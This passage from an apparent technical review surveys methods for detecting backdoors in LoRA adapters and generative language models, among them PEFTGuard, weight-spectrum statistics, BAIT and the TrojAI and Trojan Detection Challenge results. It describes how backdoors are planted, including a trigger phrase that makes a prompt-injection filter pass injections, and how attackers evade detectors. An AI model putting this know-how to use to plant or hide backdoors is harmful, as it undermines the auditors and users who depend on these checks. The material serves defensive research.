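An attacker who trained specifically against Khilar's statistic also succeeded. Recovery fell from two of two models to none at each of four strengths of the attack, while the attack success rate was 1.00 and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. The trigger still ranked first at one or more individual sites in all eight of these models, but the method missed it because it kept only the highest score over all sites. A list of the top candidate from each of the ten sites would have included the trigger every time, but Khilar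 did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause on clean models.

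## Scanning LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is easier to inspect than other forms of fine-tuned language model. The file contains the factors of the weight change ΔW, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to find it. The uploader names the base model and has little reason to lie, because an adapter works properly only on the base used to train it. Adapters also take little compute to train, so researchers can produce the hundreds or thousands of labelled examples that a meta-classifier needs.

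Adapters are also convenient for attackers, because people download them from public repositories and load them onto a base model they already trust. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) puts the number on public hubs in the hundreds of thousands. An attacker can also combine a trojaned adapter with a popular clean one and publish the result.

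A hub that scans the weights of uploaded adapters doesn't need to load the right base model, choose prompts or recognise a payload without knowing the trigger, as it would if it tested each adapter by running it. Computing one of Lelle's statistics takes less than a second per adapter on a single processor thread.

### A neural network trained on thousands of adapters

PEFTGuard, a detector by Sun and colleagues, takes an adapter's whole weight difference as input. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.) The detector multiplies out BA for the query and value matrices of every layer, which gives adapters of every rank the same input size, and stacks the results. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small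 learned filters across the matrices, shrinks the stack, and an MLP then classifies the adapter as clean or trojaned.

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a benchmark of 13,300 adapters, to train and test the detector. Most settings have 250 clean and 250 trojaned adapters that share a base model, a dataset and an adapter type. The tasks include classifying film reviews and news, answering questions and following general instructions. Every attack poisoned 5% of the training examples. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a biblical style. Two instruction datasets used the glitch token "SolidGoldMagikarp" or a sentence mentioning Manchester United as the trigger, with toxic text as the payload.

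For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the adapters and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every dataset and attack on Llama 2 7B, and for six other base models. With only 100 training adapters, it was 97%. On adapters for RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, PICCOLO reached 76%. MNTD, an older meta-classifier that learns from a model's responses to a set of queries, reached 88% on the same adapters but only 51% on the instruction-following ones.

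The classifier relies on detail that simple summaries discard. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages over regions of the matrices, accuracy fell to 50% and the AUC to 0.74. Taking the maximum of each region instead gave 89% accuracy.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use far fewer features. Their detector looks at the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer and computes five statistics for each. If ΔW has singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_r and entries w with mean m, the statistics are

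- the largest singular value, σ_1
- the Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ σ_i²)
- the concentration, E = σ_1 / Σ σ_i
- the spectral entropy, H = −Σ π_i ln π_i, where π_i = σ_i / Σ σ_j
- the kurtosis, K = mean of (w − m)⁴ / (mean of (w − m)²)²

E is high and H is low when one direction dominates the update. K is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

Take a rank-2 adapter for a 4 × 4 matrix. Let B have columns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and let A have rows (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). The first two rows of ΔW = BA are then (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and the last two are (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Its singular values are 3 and 1. The table compares it with two other updates that have the same Frobenius norm:

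| Statistic | ΔW above | Entries 3 and 1 on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | Two diagonal entries of 2.24, zeros elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_1 | 3 | 3 | 2.24 |
| ‖ΔW‖ | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| K | 1.0 | 11.4 | 6.1 |

The first two updates have the same singular values, and only kurtosis separates them. The third has the same overall size but spreads it evenly over two directions.

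The detector computes the singular values of BA without decomposing the full-sized matrix. It factors B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where each Q has orthonormal columns. The matrix R_B R_Aᵀ, which is only 16 × 16 at rank 16, has the same non-zero singular values as BA. Kurtosis depends on the individual entries of BA, so the detector computes the full product for that statistic.

Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers, which the detector standardises and passes to a logistic regression. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate regression for each of the base models Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, they used 400 clean adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets, and 100 trojaned ones. Half of the trojaned adapters used the trigger "cf" and half used "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data poisoned. They set aside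 a fifth of the adapters to choose the threshold. When the clean and trojaned scores did not overlap, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest trojaned score.

The final test used 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones for each base model, and the detector classified all 300 correctly. This is strong evidence that the two groups differ, but 50 clean adapters per base model are too few to rule out a 5% false positive rate.

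### Norms across 196 matrices

Lelle studied adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI application. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the filter label an injection as benign. To plant this backdoor, Lelle copied k injection prompts from the training set, put the trigger in front of each, relabeled the copies as benign, and added them to the 546 clean examples. With k = 25, the backdoor worked every time and clean accuracy stayed at about 95%.

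These adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, four in attention and three in the MLP, for a total of 196. For each one, Lelle computed the normalised norm

n = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in d_out)

where d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the matrix. This is the root mean square of the entries of BA, and is 3.16/4 = 0.79 in the rank-2 example. Lelle also computed the spectral entropy H, other measures of concentration, and ln(‖B‖/‖A‖), then summarised each over the matrices to get 19 statistics per adapter.

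The best statistic was the standard deviation of n across the 196 matrices. It separated four clean adapters from 30 trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples with an AUC of 1.00. The MLP's gate matrices had the largest norms in clean adapters, and their norms also grew the most after poisoning, by 2.9%, which widened the spread. The norms of the attention matrices grew by 0.4% to 1.4%.

The clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the others from 1.062 to 1.119. Lelle describes the gap as about ten times the spread of the clean adapters, but by these figures it is about a third of that spread. A fifth clean adapter could easily have landed above the threshold.

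An attacker could set the logarithm of ‖B‖/‖A‖ to any value after training without changing what the adapter does. In the rank-2 example, doubling B and halving A raises it from −0.11 to 1.27. The statistic separated the two groups fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87, only because nobody had tampered with it.

### What the scores respond to

A classifier that separates the two groups may have learned to recognise poisoned training data, or some other difference in how the researchers trained each group, instead of a working backdoor. Two results suggest that this happens.

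AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The backdoors in Sun and colleagues' AdaLoRA adapters had an average attack success rate of only 11%. PEFTGuard, trained on other AdaLoRA adapters, still classified these with 100% accuracy. Sun and colleagues deliberately included weak backdoors because they considered an adapter that only sometimes produces toxic text still a risk. The result also means that the classifier can recognise poisoned training even when the trigger usually fails.

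Lelle's figures show the same thing at low doses. Single adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had attack success rates of 0% to 2%, no higher than a clean adapter's. Their norm statistics were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean maximum of 1.052, and two were higher than the average for adapters with 15 poisoned examples. A hub's operators might want to know that someone poisoned the training data even if the attack failed. But a detector that flags failed attacks could also flag adapters trained on harmless data that changes the weights in similar ways.

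The studies differ in how closely they match their clean and trojaned adapters. Lelle's are the best matched. Every adapter in the main comparison was trained on the same 546 clean examples for 200 steps, with the same learning rate and rank, so the groups differed only in the added examples and the random seed. Sun and colleagues drew the clean and poisoned training sets at random from the same task data, so the task cannot explain differences between the adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their clean adapters on eight datasets, but do not state the clean data, number of steps or learning rate used for the trojaned ones. If the trojaned adapters all came from one dataset, the regression could have learned to recognise that dataset.

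None of the three studies includes control fine-tunes. They would be easy to add to Lelle's experiment by keeping the label "injection" on the copied prompts. A fine-tune that teaches a harmless exception would be a harder test. For example, a company might train its filter to accept injections that carry the signature of its own security testers. The adapter would have to learn the same kind of rule as a trojaned one, and its norms might grow just as much.

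The studies also differ on which statistics work best. In Lelle's adapters, norms separated the groups well and most measures of concentration were near chance. In the adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, norms were the weakest statistics, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61 when used alone, while E, H and K reached 0.75 to 0.98. How the clean adapters were trained may explain the difference. Lelle's all learned one task in the same way, so a 2% or 3% increase in norm stood out. Norms vary much more among adapters for eight different tasks, so an increase that small would not stand out. A public hub is more like the second case, and its users also choose their own learning rates and training lengths.

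A varied calibration set does not guarantee a varied test. The 50 clean test adapters in the experiment by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from four of the eight datasets, covering instructions, mathematics and question answering. Code and sentiment classification appeared only in calibration, so the test did not measure false positives on those tasks. A sentiment adapter learns to give one-word answers, and its update might be concentrated like a backdoor's.

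### Other ranks, adapter types and base models

PEFTGuard works well on ranks it hasn't seen. After training on rank 256, it scored between 96% and 100% on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048. It also scored at least 99% on three variants of LoRA: QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a base model stored in about four bits per weight; LoRA+, which uses a higher learning rate for B than for A; and DoRA, which trains the length and direction of the weights separately.

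On AdaLoRA adapters, the classifier trained on ordinary LoRA had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.00. It ranked every trojaned adapter below every clean one, so it had found a real difference between the groups but scored them in reverse. An auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to notice the reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank leaves a different pattern in the weights. Low rank alone can't be the cause, because the LoRA+ adapters also had rank 8.

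Lelle's norm statistic depends heavily on rank. It still separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but the threshold from rank 16 flagged nothing at rank 8 and every adapter at rank 32. Going from rank 16 to 32 raised the clean values by about 0.22, nearly five times the average effect of poisoning. The auditor can read the rank in the adapter's configuration file and use a matching threshold, but cannot do the same for the amount and variety of the training data, which the file does not record.

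The statistics don't carry over between base models either. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the norms had an AUC of 0.56, while their mean had an AUC of 1.00. That test compared three clean adapters with three poisoned ones, so random scores would give an AUC of 1.00 one time in 20. Lelle tried 19 statistics, so a perfect score for some of them is weak evidence. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the statistics worked well. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the matrices change size. Sun and colleagues tried shrinking all inputs to a common size, which worked on the base models in the training set, but they did not settle whether it works on others.

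### Attacks missing from the training set

PEFTGuard usually did much worse on kinds of trigger that were missing from its training set. Sun and colleagues trained it on news-classification adapters with one kind of trigger and tested it on the others. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the AUC:

| Trigger in training | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
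|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% / 1.00 | 54% / 0.85 | 54% / 0.89 | 64% / 0.97 |
| Rare word | 50% / 0.67 | 100% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.66 |
| Sentence structure | 61% / 0.85 | 57% / 0.83 | 99% / 1.00 | 95% / 0.99 |
| Biblical style | 50% / 0.72 | 50% / 0.80 | 50% / 0.85 | 100% / 1.00 |

A classifier that gives every adapter the same label gets 50% accuracy. Many of the AUCs are much higher than 50%, so the scores are still informative, but the threshold is in the wrong place. An auditor can't correct the threshold without labelled examples of the new attack.

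Sun and colleagues raised accuracy on the fourth kind of trigger to between 90% and 95% by training on the other three together. This also required adding a contrastive loss, which pulled together the internal representations of adapters with the same label, and averaging the weights of three separately trained classifiers. Without the averaging, accuracy on the sentence-structure trigger was 68%, and with only two kinds of trigger in training it was at most 59%. All four sets contain the same clean adapters, so unless they were split identically each time, the classifier may have seen some of the clean test adapters during training.

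All four attacks in this test make the model answer "World" for any news item, so the new triggers were tested only with a familiar payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector only on the two triggers used for calibration.

### Which layers and matrices carry the signal

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues usually trained their adapters on a single layer, layer 21, and the detector reads that layer. When they tried other layers, separation was much clearer at the later ones. A combined measure of separability, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Changing the rank from 8 to 32 at layer 21 had less effect. Ordinary adapters change many layers, so the backdoor may not be in the layer the detector reads.

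Part of the signal comes from the payload. For Llama, they decoded the strongest direction of the output matrix into tokens, as in the logit lens, and looked for pieces of the word "HACKED", the attack's payload. In the adapters with 5% poisoning, the highest-ranked piece was about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, the top 20 tokens usually contained no pieces of the word, as in clean adapters. The detector still caught the adapters with 1% poisoning, so it must also use other differences.

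PEFTGuard reached 100% on adapters that changed only query matrices, only key matrices or only value matrices. In each test, the backdoor had to be in the matrices that the adapter changed, so the results don't show where the backdoor would be if training could also change the MLP.

Lelle's adapters could change both attention and MLP weights, and the backdoor depended mainly on the MLP. Lelle ran a trojaned adapter on triggered prompts while replacing the outputs of one type of matrix, in four consecutive layers, with those of a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the attack succeeded on 73% of the prompts. Replacing the outputs of the MLP's down matrices (W_out) in layers 18 to 21 cut the success rate to 3%. Replacing gate-matrix outputs cut it to no lower than 10%, and replacing value-matrix outputs to no lower than 47%. The down matrices mattered more to the backdoor than the gate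 matrices, even though the gate matrices had grown the most. This test used only one trojaned adapter and one clean one.

A scanner that reads only attention matrices could therefore miss an adapter that changes only the MLP. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector is even more restrictive, because it can compute only 10 of its 20 numbers for an adapter that changes only the query and value matrices.

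### Attackers who train a copy of the detector

An attacker can download PADBench, train a similar classifier and adjust a trojaned adapter until that classifier calls it clean. Sun and colleagues tested this with several standard methods for fooling neural networks, assuming that the attacker had the same training data and settings as the defender. Random noise never fooled PEFTGuard, even when it was strong enough to damage the adapter. Optimised changes did:

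| Change to the adapter | Evades PEFTGuard | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Small optimised change (C&W) | 34% | 97% | 94% |
| Larger change (PGD) | 65% | 97% | 79% |
| Still larger change (I-FGSM) | 100% | 97% | 46% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that evading the detector weakens the backdoor. But the attack success rate varies widely. In the last row, its standard deviation is 0.48, close to the highest possible value for that mean. If this describes differences between adapters, almost half of them kept a backdoor that nearly always worked, and all of them evaded the detector. An attacker can test each adapter before uploading it and needs only one that works.

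Neither of the other two studies tests its detector against an attacker who knows how it works. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that such an attacker could spread the update over more directions to avoid detection, possibly weakening the backdoor.

### Running the adapter on probe prompts

Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which runs the adapter. It adds each of 21 prefixes to the start of the test set's injection prompts and records how often the filter classifies them as benign. The prefixes are the real trigger, five other citations of RFCs (internet standards documents), five citations of other technical standards, five random phrases and five claims of authority. The detector then computes the average rate and the gap between that and the highest rate. For an adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the highest rate was 1.00 and the average 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. For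 a clean adapter the gap was 0.02.

Both numbers perfectly separated the four clean adapters from the 30 trojaned ones, even when the prefixes didn't include the real trigger. Other RFC citations were enough because the model had learned to react to "RFC" in general. After training with 50 poisoned examples, new RFC citations activated the trojan 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards did so 17% of the time. When Lelle removed every RFC citation from the probes, the gap detected 25 of the 30 trojaned adapters and the average detected 26. The missed adapters all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and the norm statistic detected all of them.

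The behavioural threshold transferred better than the weight thresholds. Without any adjustment, it correctly classified one clean and three trojaned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B. Trained on the same poisoned examples, Llama had learned to react to the opening "per" instead of "RFC". The meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which starts with the same token, set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time in two of the three trojaned adapters.

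The detector failed on a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", when no prefix resembled it. The model learned most of the phrase instead of a single word, and the three trojaned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, against 0.029 for a clean one. With the complete set of probes, the same clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold, so it would have been a false alarm. The test set has only 60 injection prompts, so one extra mistake raises a prefix's rate by 0.017, and one or two prompts can decide whether an adapter crosses the threshold.

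Using the behavioural detector also requires choosing which error to count. For a prompt-injection filter, the obvious choice is classifying an injection as benign, but an adapter that writes code or holds conversations has no equivalent error.

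## The detection contests on generative language models

An auditor who runs a generative model rarely knows which outputs to count as errors. Two public contests tested detectors in that situation. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, competitors received the payloads and had to find the triggers. In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, competitors received neither payloads nor triggers and had to decide which models were trojaned.

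### Finding triggers when the payload is known

The organisers of the 2023 challenge fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, and planted 1,000 backdoors in each model, with ten triggers for each of 100 payload strings. Competitors received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One version of the task used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and another used one with 1.4 billion. A search could take at most two days on one A100 GPU. Competitors knew the models were trojaned, so the contest tested trigger recovery, not model-level detection.

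The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores. Recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For each planted trigger, it takes the best match among the guesses, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) ignores the planted triggers and measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when the input is a guessed trigger. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results for methods that use gradients to choose the tokens of a trigger:

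| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token in the candidate trigger, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best one. The winning team's version almost always produced the payload, but the triggers it found barely resembled the planted ones. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because they happen to share a few words with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a retrospective on the contest, reports a random baseline of 0.14. The best entry scored only 0.027 above that baseline, and the other five methods in the table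 did worse than random sentences.

Recall was low because a great many strings that nobody planted also make the model produce the payload. Most teams reached a REASR near 100%, and Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary searches, which don't use gradients, could do so. They tried several objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but none did. In the models from the development phase, changing a few tokens of a planted trigger could make the payload more likely. The organisers planted the triggers more tightly in the final models, but strings that worked better than the planted triggers could still be found with a longer search.

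One team found that searching for one payload's trigger was much faster when the search started from a planted trigger for another payload, even when the two had nothing in common. The fine-tuning had apparently linked the backdoors. This helped the team find working triggers, but not the ones the organisers had planted.

The contest gives auditors reason to be cautious about trigger inversion on generative models. A string that forces a harmful output may be unrelated to any backdoor, and the contest included no clean models, so it could not show how easily a search finds such strings when there is no backdoor. Competitors also had advantages that real auditors seldom have, including a complete list of payloads and examples of the triggers.

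### TrojAI's round on Llama 2

In TrojAI's round 19, llm-pretrain-apr2024, participants had to detect which models were trojaned. According to NIST, the models were versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, refined by full fine-tuning or LoRA to predict the next token. The triggers and payloads were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, and a model could contain several backdoors.

Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators poisoned 1% or 2% of the data, trained for 1 to 16 epochs, and placed the payload either directly after the trigger or anywhere later in the text. A trojaned model qualified for the round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators also required a score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to exclude models that the poisoning had ruined. They trained 209 models to obtain the 24 in the round.

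The final report's tables of weight-analysis results stop at round 18, so they include no score for a detector that read only these models' weights. Competitors had only twelve labelled models to learn from, while the linear weight classifier needed about 50 on smaller models. By July 2024, four teams had detectors with an AUC of 1.00. At least two of them, SRI and a group led from Purdue University, looked for the payload in the model's output probabilities instead of classifying weights.

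### BAIT

The Purdue group's earlier detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers. Its entry for this round, *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), searches for the payload instead. BAIT relies on the model having learned to predict each payload token from everything before it, including the trigger and the earlier payload tokens. If the payload is an unusual sentence, its first few tokens may be enough to make the rest likely.

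They express this as an approximate lower bound. Let a payload have m tokens, and let Q(t) be the average probability of its t-th token when the first t − 1 are already in place but the trigger need not be. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / (ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1))

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, α is the probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, β is the probability of the correct answer on ordinary examples, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

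The two terms in the denominator account for poisoned examples and ordinary text, either of which could begin like the payload. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the term for poisoned examples is about 0.0098 at t = 2, and the term for ordinary text is about 0.0000013, some 7,000 times smaller. The poisoned examples therefore determine the prediction even though they make up only 1% of the data, and the bound stays above 0.78 up to the last token.

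The derivation assumes that the payload occurs only in poisoned examples, that the model is about equally certain of each payload token, and that errors on ordinary text are spread evenly over the vocabulary. The last assumption fits common openings such as "We" poorly. The bound can therefore fail in practice, especially in the first few tokens.

BAIT has no way to know the payload's first token, so it tries every token in the vocabulary:

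1. Append the token to each of 20 ordinary prompts and average the model's next-token probabilities over them.
2. If the average is concentrated on one token, add that token to the sequence. If it is spread widely, drop the sequence and move on to the next first token.
3. In between, take the five likeliest tokens, look one step further for each, and choose the one whose best continuation has the highest probability.
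4. Repeat until the sequence ends or reaches 20 tokens. Its score is the average probability of the tokens added after the first.
5. Flag the model if the best score over all first tokens exceeds 0.9.

The look-ahead step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of the next-token probabilities. One of Shen and colleagues' test models had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the averaged probabilities were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which scored 0.37, and the backdoor went undetected. With the look-ahead, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at about 0.68.

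BAIT needs only the next-token probabilities, not the weights or the base model, so it can scan a model behind an API. Another group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, call the same sign "sequence lock", where a trojaned model generates its payload with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

### The memorization score

SRI's method treats a backdoor as a sequence that the model has memorized. It splits a sequence into a prefix x and a suffix y and computes

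MS(x, y) = P(x, y) log(P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)))

which is the contribution of this pair to the mutual information between prefixes and suffixes. The score is high if the sequence is reasonably likely and the suffix is much more likely after this prefix than elsewhere. The probability P(y) would require a sum over all possible prefixes, so SRI estimates it by sampling.

Suppose two prefixes each have a probability of 0.001. The first is followed by its suffix 90% of the time, and that suffix occurs nowhere else, so P(y) is 0.0009. The score is 0.0009 × ln 1,000, or about 0.0062. The second prefix is followed by a common suffix, with P(y) = 0.001, only 1% of the time. Its score is 0.00001 × ln 10, or about 0.000023, which is 270 times smaller.

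SRI generated candidate sequences with heuristics, searched for the split that gave each one its highest score, and flagged models with suspiciously high scores. This ranked the models in the round perfectly (AUC 1.00), but the probabilities were not very confident. The cross-entropy was 0.28, the same as for a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.76.

The score measures memorization, whatever its cause, so a clean model that has memorized a software licence or a famous poem could also contain sequences with high scores. SRI also used the score to rank text extracted from a language model by how likely it was to come from the training data, which brought small improvements.

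### BAIT on more models

The round's few models say little about how often a detector would flag clean ones, so the wider tests of BAIT carry more weight. The final report describes a test on 125 models in which BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 and five other methods averaged 0.61. Shen and colleagues later extended the test to 153 models:

| Models | Trojaned | Clean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | About half | About half | Average AUC 0.98 |
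| 20 larger open models, up to 70 billion parameters | 12 | 8 | AUC 1.00 for each of four architectures |
| Eight models, covering four other attacks | 4 | 4 | Trojaned 0.91 to 0.94, clean 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Three OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's API | 3 | None | 0.99 or higher |

The last two rows give BAIT's scores. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same API scored far below the threshold.

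On the 122 open models, BAIT's precision and recall at a threshold of 0.9 imply that it made only two mistakes. It missed one trojaned Gemma model and flagged one clean Mistral model. Scanning a Llama 2 model took about five minutes, but scanning a Gemma model took 40, because Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and Llama 2's has 32,000.

The comparison with the five other methods mainly shows how hard it is to search for a trigger and a payload at once. DBS, GCG, PEZ, GBDA and UAT normally need a known target, so Shen and colleagues adapted them to build the payload one token at a time while also adjusting the trigger. In one trojaned model, the loss fluctuated and ended near 4.5 for all four methods they tried, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. None of the five methods compares the suspect model with its base model, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.61 does not show how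 BAIT compares with detectors that use weight differences.

Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how BAIT works. The attacker scatters tokens from the payload through ordinary answers, which teaches the model that the payload's first token doesn't have to be followed by the second. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned and another 10% contained the scattered tokens, BAIT's score was still 0.93. At 20% each, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the trigger still worked about 91% of the time. But the quality of ordinary answers dropped by a third, and the model produced the payload on 9% of prompts without the trigger, which users would probably notice.

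At 30% each, the trigger always worked and the score fell to 0.76. That is below the threshold but well above the 0.35 that a clean model scored in the same experiment. A lower threshold would have caught this attacker but also caused more false alarms.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The rule that every trigger must work more than 95% of the time made the round easier. An attacker who can send a trigger ten times may accept a much lower rate, because a trigger that works 30% of the time then has a 97% chance of working at least once.

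Reese and colleagues ran the teams' detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out because their backdoors were too weak. They reran every submission for round 15, which used question-answering classifiers. The median AUC fell by less than 0.05, although triggered inputs in most of the excluded models scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on a measure for which the official round required 0.75.

The language models gave a different result. Reese and colleagues found 12 models that had kept their general ability but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. They used these models to test the four detectors that had scored perfectly on the official test. The detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. With so few models, the exact AUCs mean little, but a perfect score on the official test did not guarantee detection of weaker backdoors.

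BAIT's bound suggests one reason. In the earlier example, reducing α from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the bound for the last token from 0.78 to about 0.27. The true probability can be higher than the bound, but the signal BAIT relies on is no longer guaranteed.

Where the evaluators placed the payload also made a difference. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise inputs that set off a backdoor. In 40 models from the same production run, the best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUC of 0.998 if the payload had come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. These probes need labelled triggered inputs, so they can't find an unknown backdoor. But the results indicate that the same kind of trigger and payload can be much harder for probes to detect if the attacker builds the training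 examples differently.

### Natural trojans

Some of TrojAI's false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are harmful behaviours that a model learns from patterns in ordinary training data, without any attacker. For example, a language model trained on text full of stereotypes may respond to certain phrasings with abuse. TrojAI studied such weaknesses mostly in image models, where evaluators could probe for them by pasting small patches onto pictures.

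The final report's chapter on natural trojans in language models examines deliberately poisoned models. One is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, poisoned through RLHF, that gives harmful answers after the word "CalatheaOrnata". The others are two 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models that respond condescendingly, one when the input contains "thick" and the other when it contains "seriously". Reese and colleagues measured the models' attention to each word.

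In the Llama model, the trigger received a large share of the attention, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a single question about robbing a bank, and the analysis sums the attention to all the tokens in a word. This inflates the share for "CalatheaOrnata", which the tokenizer splits into seven tokens. The Gemma test is better because it includes a clean model. Over five prompts per trigger, the model trained on a trigger attended to it more than either the clean model or the model trained on the other trigger did. An auditor would have to know the trigger to make this comparison.

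The chapter therefore does not establish how often clean language models have natural trojans, or how often a detector would mistake them for planted ones. The unplanted strings from the 2023 challenge are related, but they came from models that already contained 1,000 backdoors.

BAIT and the memorization score could also flag harmless models. A customer-service model that answers every off-topic question with the same sentence might well exceed the threshold, because it too completes a fixed string with near certainty. The clean models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned themselves may not reveal this problem, since they learned from varied instruction data. BAIT does output the sentence, so an auditor could judge whether it looks malicious.

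### Payloads with no fixed wording

The payloads in TrojAI's round suited these detectors very well. Each was a long, fixed string of random words, so almost no ordinary text would continue the same way. Shen and colleagues say they focus mainly on payloads that stay the same whatever the prompt.

The condescending Gemma models' answers depend on the question, so no first token leads to the same continuation across 20 different prompts. BAIT would probably give such a model about the same score as a clean one. The same applies to a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests or criticise a particular politician. Very short payloads are also hard for BAIT to detect, because a one-token payload leaves nothing to predict after the first token.

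Code is an intermediate case, since an insecure function call may keep some of its wording while the surrounding code changes. BAIT could probably detect such a payload only through the fixed wording, and a short call would provide little of it.

Reese and colleagues also call large language models an unsolved security challenge, despite the perfect scores, and describe the programme's work on them as introductory. The programme did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than 7 billion parameters, and it had little opportunity to study backdoors planted during instruction tuning or RLHF.

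## Why weight signals weaken as models grow

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set. They write that it degrades significantly on large, complex architectures because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The programme has little direct evidence about large models, since its published weight-analysis scores stop before the round on Llama 2. The conclusion rests mainly on one experiment with models of different sizes and on the arguments that a large model gives a backdoor more room to hide and that detectors for large models have too few labelled examples to learn from. If only the second argument is right, building more labelled models would solve the problem.

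### Room to hide

The capacity argument runs as follows:

1. Many small weight changes can add up to the same effect on the output as a few large ones.
2. A small model with a hard task needs nearly all of its weights for that task. Training can fit in a backdoor only by making changes large enough to stand out.
3. A model much larger than its task requires has many weights that the task barely uses, so training can spread the backdoor across them.
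4. Those weights differ from model to model anyway, and small changes disappear in this variation.

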